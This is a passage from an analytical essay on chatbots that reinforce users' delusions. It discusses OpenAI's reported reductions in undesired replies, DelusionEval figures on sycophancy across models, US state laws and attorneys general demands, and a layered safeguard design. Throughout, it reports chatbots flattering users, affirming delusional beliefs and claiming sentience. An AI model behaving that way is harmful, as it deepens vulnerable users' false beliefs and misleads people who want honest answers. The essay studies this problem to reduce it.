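OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, including psychosis and mania, and by 80% in conversations involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. Both figures compare real conversations before and after the update. When clinicians rated replies to difficult mental health conversations, they found that the updated model gave only 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the 65% figure, because the clinicians' comparison used an older model and a deliberately hard set of conversations.

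"Undesired" means that a reply broke OpenAI's own guidelines. Nobody has measured whether fewer users became deluded. The effect on users could be much smaller or much larger than 65%, depending on how replies cause harm. For example, if 30% of replies to a deluded user were undesired before the update and 10.5% after it, and replies were independent of each other, the chance of at least one undesired reply in a 20-reply conversation would fall only from 99.9% to 89%. If one such reply is enough to strengthen the delusion, the update would achieve little. But if harm requires five undesired replies in a row, the chance that any given five consecutive replies are all undesired would fall by more than 99%.

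DelusionEval provides independent evidence about replies. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, delusional behaviour fell by more than two thirds, but sycophancy fell by only about 40%. Newer models don't always do better, since delusional behaviour had earlier risen from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% with GPT-4o. Every user can therefore lose a universal safeguard at once when a company releases a new model.

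The best evidence about beliefs comes from the experiment in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the average rise in belief by two thirds. The participants weren't deluded, but the result shows that a rule applied to everyone can change what people believe.

If harm fell by the same 65% as undesired replies, the universal measure would do better than the targeted one in every row of the break-even table. If it fell by 39%, the universal measure would be better only when vulnerable users suffered less than about 55% of the harm, counting only correct flags. If it fell by 10%, targeting would nearly always be better. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these reductions.

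### Laws and official demands in late 2026

The United States has no federal law on AI therapy or mental health chatbots. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app company's website, lists 18 state laws as of 25 October. Six states have laws about AI therapy. Illinois, for example, has banned AI therapy since August 2025 unless a licensed professional conducts it. Another twelve laws, in eleven states, cover "companion" chatbots. They require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

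State laws on AI companion chatbots differ in how far they protect adults. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), five states, including New York and Colorado, require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI, whatever the user's age. Connecticut and Washington require the reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it every three hours, but only for minors. These laws have all passed, but some may not yet be in force.

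California's first companion chatbot law is in force, and users can sue companies that break it (JD Supra, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). In September 2026 the state added another law, which limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans and obliges operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the second law.

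These laws are only loosely related to delusions. The provisions JCOTS identifies as common to most state proposals cover disclosure, suicide, false claims to hold a professional licence and the protection of minors. None requires companies to prevent their chatbots from affirming delusional beliefs. Reminding users that the chatbot is an AI won't help someone who already knows this and believes the AI has chosen them.

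Many of the laws also exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, and JCOTS warns that this could leave the most widely used chatbots uncovered. It cites a British report in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed as a companion. Ms. A used ChatGPT, partly for everyday tasks.

State attorneys general have made demands that address the problem more directly. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that they wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies in December 2025. According to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, they asked the companies to adopt policies on "sycophantic and delusional outputs", notify users who had received such replies, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter is a request,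 not a law, and it uses "delusional" very broadly to cover any output that is false or likely to mislead, including ordinary factual errors.

JCOTS acknowledges there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends a law, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because the law would require companies to report incidents, which researchers could then study. It also proposes reviewing the results after a year, which is sensible given how little evidence there is.

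### The costs of protecting everyone

*Combating Disease Mongering* recounts Rose's warning that population measures give each person only a small chance of benefiting while exposing everyone to the side effects. In the earlier example, a billion users had 17,800 excess cases of psychotic disorder a year. If a universal measure prevented 30% of them, about 187,000 people would have to use the altered chatbot for a year to prevent one case. That number would be lower if the cases included people whose delusions grew firmer without a new illness, but most users would still gain nothing.

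Masley objects to this on principle. He wants companies to treat him as an adult and thinks he should be free to have a chatbot play God, since it is "just text on a screen". He compares it to a 20-minute YouTube video that repeatedly tells listeners they are gods, which he and his friends watch as a joke. He thinks people who become delusional need therapy, medication and help avoiding such products, but they shouldn't determine what everyone else can do.

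This is a good argument against banning such conversations, but a much weaker one against a default that adults can change, because Masley could switch on the role-play and continue. He also assumes that the aim is to stop every delusion, which would require severe restrictions. A measure that prevented a third of the harm could be far milder. A chatbot also fails to respect a user's choice when it flatters someone who wants an honest opinion.

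A novelist may want a paranoid narrator who never doubts himself, and a chatbot that keeps interrupting with reassurance would be useless for this. The chatbot could play the narrator as long as the user has clearly asked for a story, and stop if the user starts to treat the events as real. Some deluded users would call their beliefs fiction to get the replies they want, but a rule strict enough to stop them would make the chatbot unusable for writers.

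A default safeguard could also lead the chatbot to correct beliefs that need no correction. A woman who says that God answered her prayer is expressing an ordinary religious belief, and the definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that a person's culture shares. A chatbot often knows little about the user's culture. If it had a billion users and wrongly challenged one in a thousand each week, it would offend a million people a week. It can avoid most of these mistakes by not taking sides on religious claims and by saving firm disagreement for claims that are impossible or dangerous, such as the claim that a user can safely stop eating.

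Making chatbots less warm may also have a downside. JCOTS cites small, short studies in which chatbot users became less lonely, depressed or anxious, though in one of them the improvement had almost disappeared after three months. Kumari and Otermans think people exaggerate the risk that safeguards will make chatbots less appealing, and suggest that honesty about uncertainty could increase trust. They may be right about the long run, but in experiments people enjoyed chatbots less when the chatbots disagreed with them.

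### A mixed design

Companies can use both approaches. Kumari and Otermans recommend several layers of protection and warn against relying only on automated detection or users' self-reports. Olisaeloka and colleagues want the response to be proportionate to the signs of risk. The table shows one way to do this, with mild defaults for everyone and stronger steps as signs of risk accumulate.

| What the chatbot has to go on | What it does |
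|---|---|
| No sign of risk | Flatters less, doesn't support impossible claims, doesn't claim to be sentient outside fiction and occasionally suggests a break |
| One strange or frightened message | Takes the fear seriously, offers an ordinary explanation and leaves open that a plausible threat may be real |
| The same idea night after night, with growing certainty | Stops elaborating on the idea, encourages sleep and contact with other people, and suggests a new conversation without the old history |
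| Signs of immediate danger | Directs the user to a crisis service or other human help |
| A request from a user who has been ill before | Applies the limits the user chose while well, such as no use after 11 p.m. |

False alarms at the early steps do little harm because only the later steps restrict anyone. The layers also make up for each other's failures. If the defaults prevented 30% of everyone's harm, the targeted measure from the break-even calculation could then be applied to what remained. Assuming it worked as well there as it would alone, the two together would prevent 40% of the harm if vulnerable users suffered 21% of it, and 69% if vulnerable users suffered 80%. Nobody knows vulnerable users' share of the harm, but the combined result depends on it less than the result of targeting alone would.

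The weakness of these defaults is that users can turn them off. A person who believes that a chatbot is secretly conscious has a strong reason to switch to a version that will agree with them. If the users who switched off the defaults accounted for 20% of the harm, the defaults would prevent 24% of it instead of 30%. A company could reduce this loss by making the change take effect the next day. The delay would hardly bother a novelist, but it would stop someone from removing the protection on impulse late at night.

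If a company gives every user the new defaults on the same day, researchers will have nobody with a different exposure for comparison, which was Rose's problem with Scottish water. The company could instead give the defaults to a random half of its users a few months early and ask volunteers from both halves how firmly they hold their beliefs and how much time they spend thinking about them.
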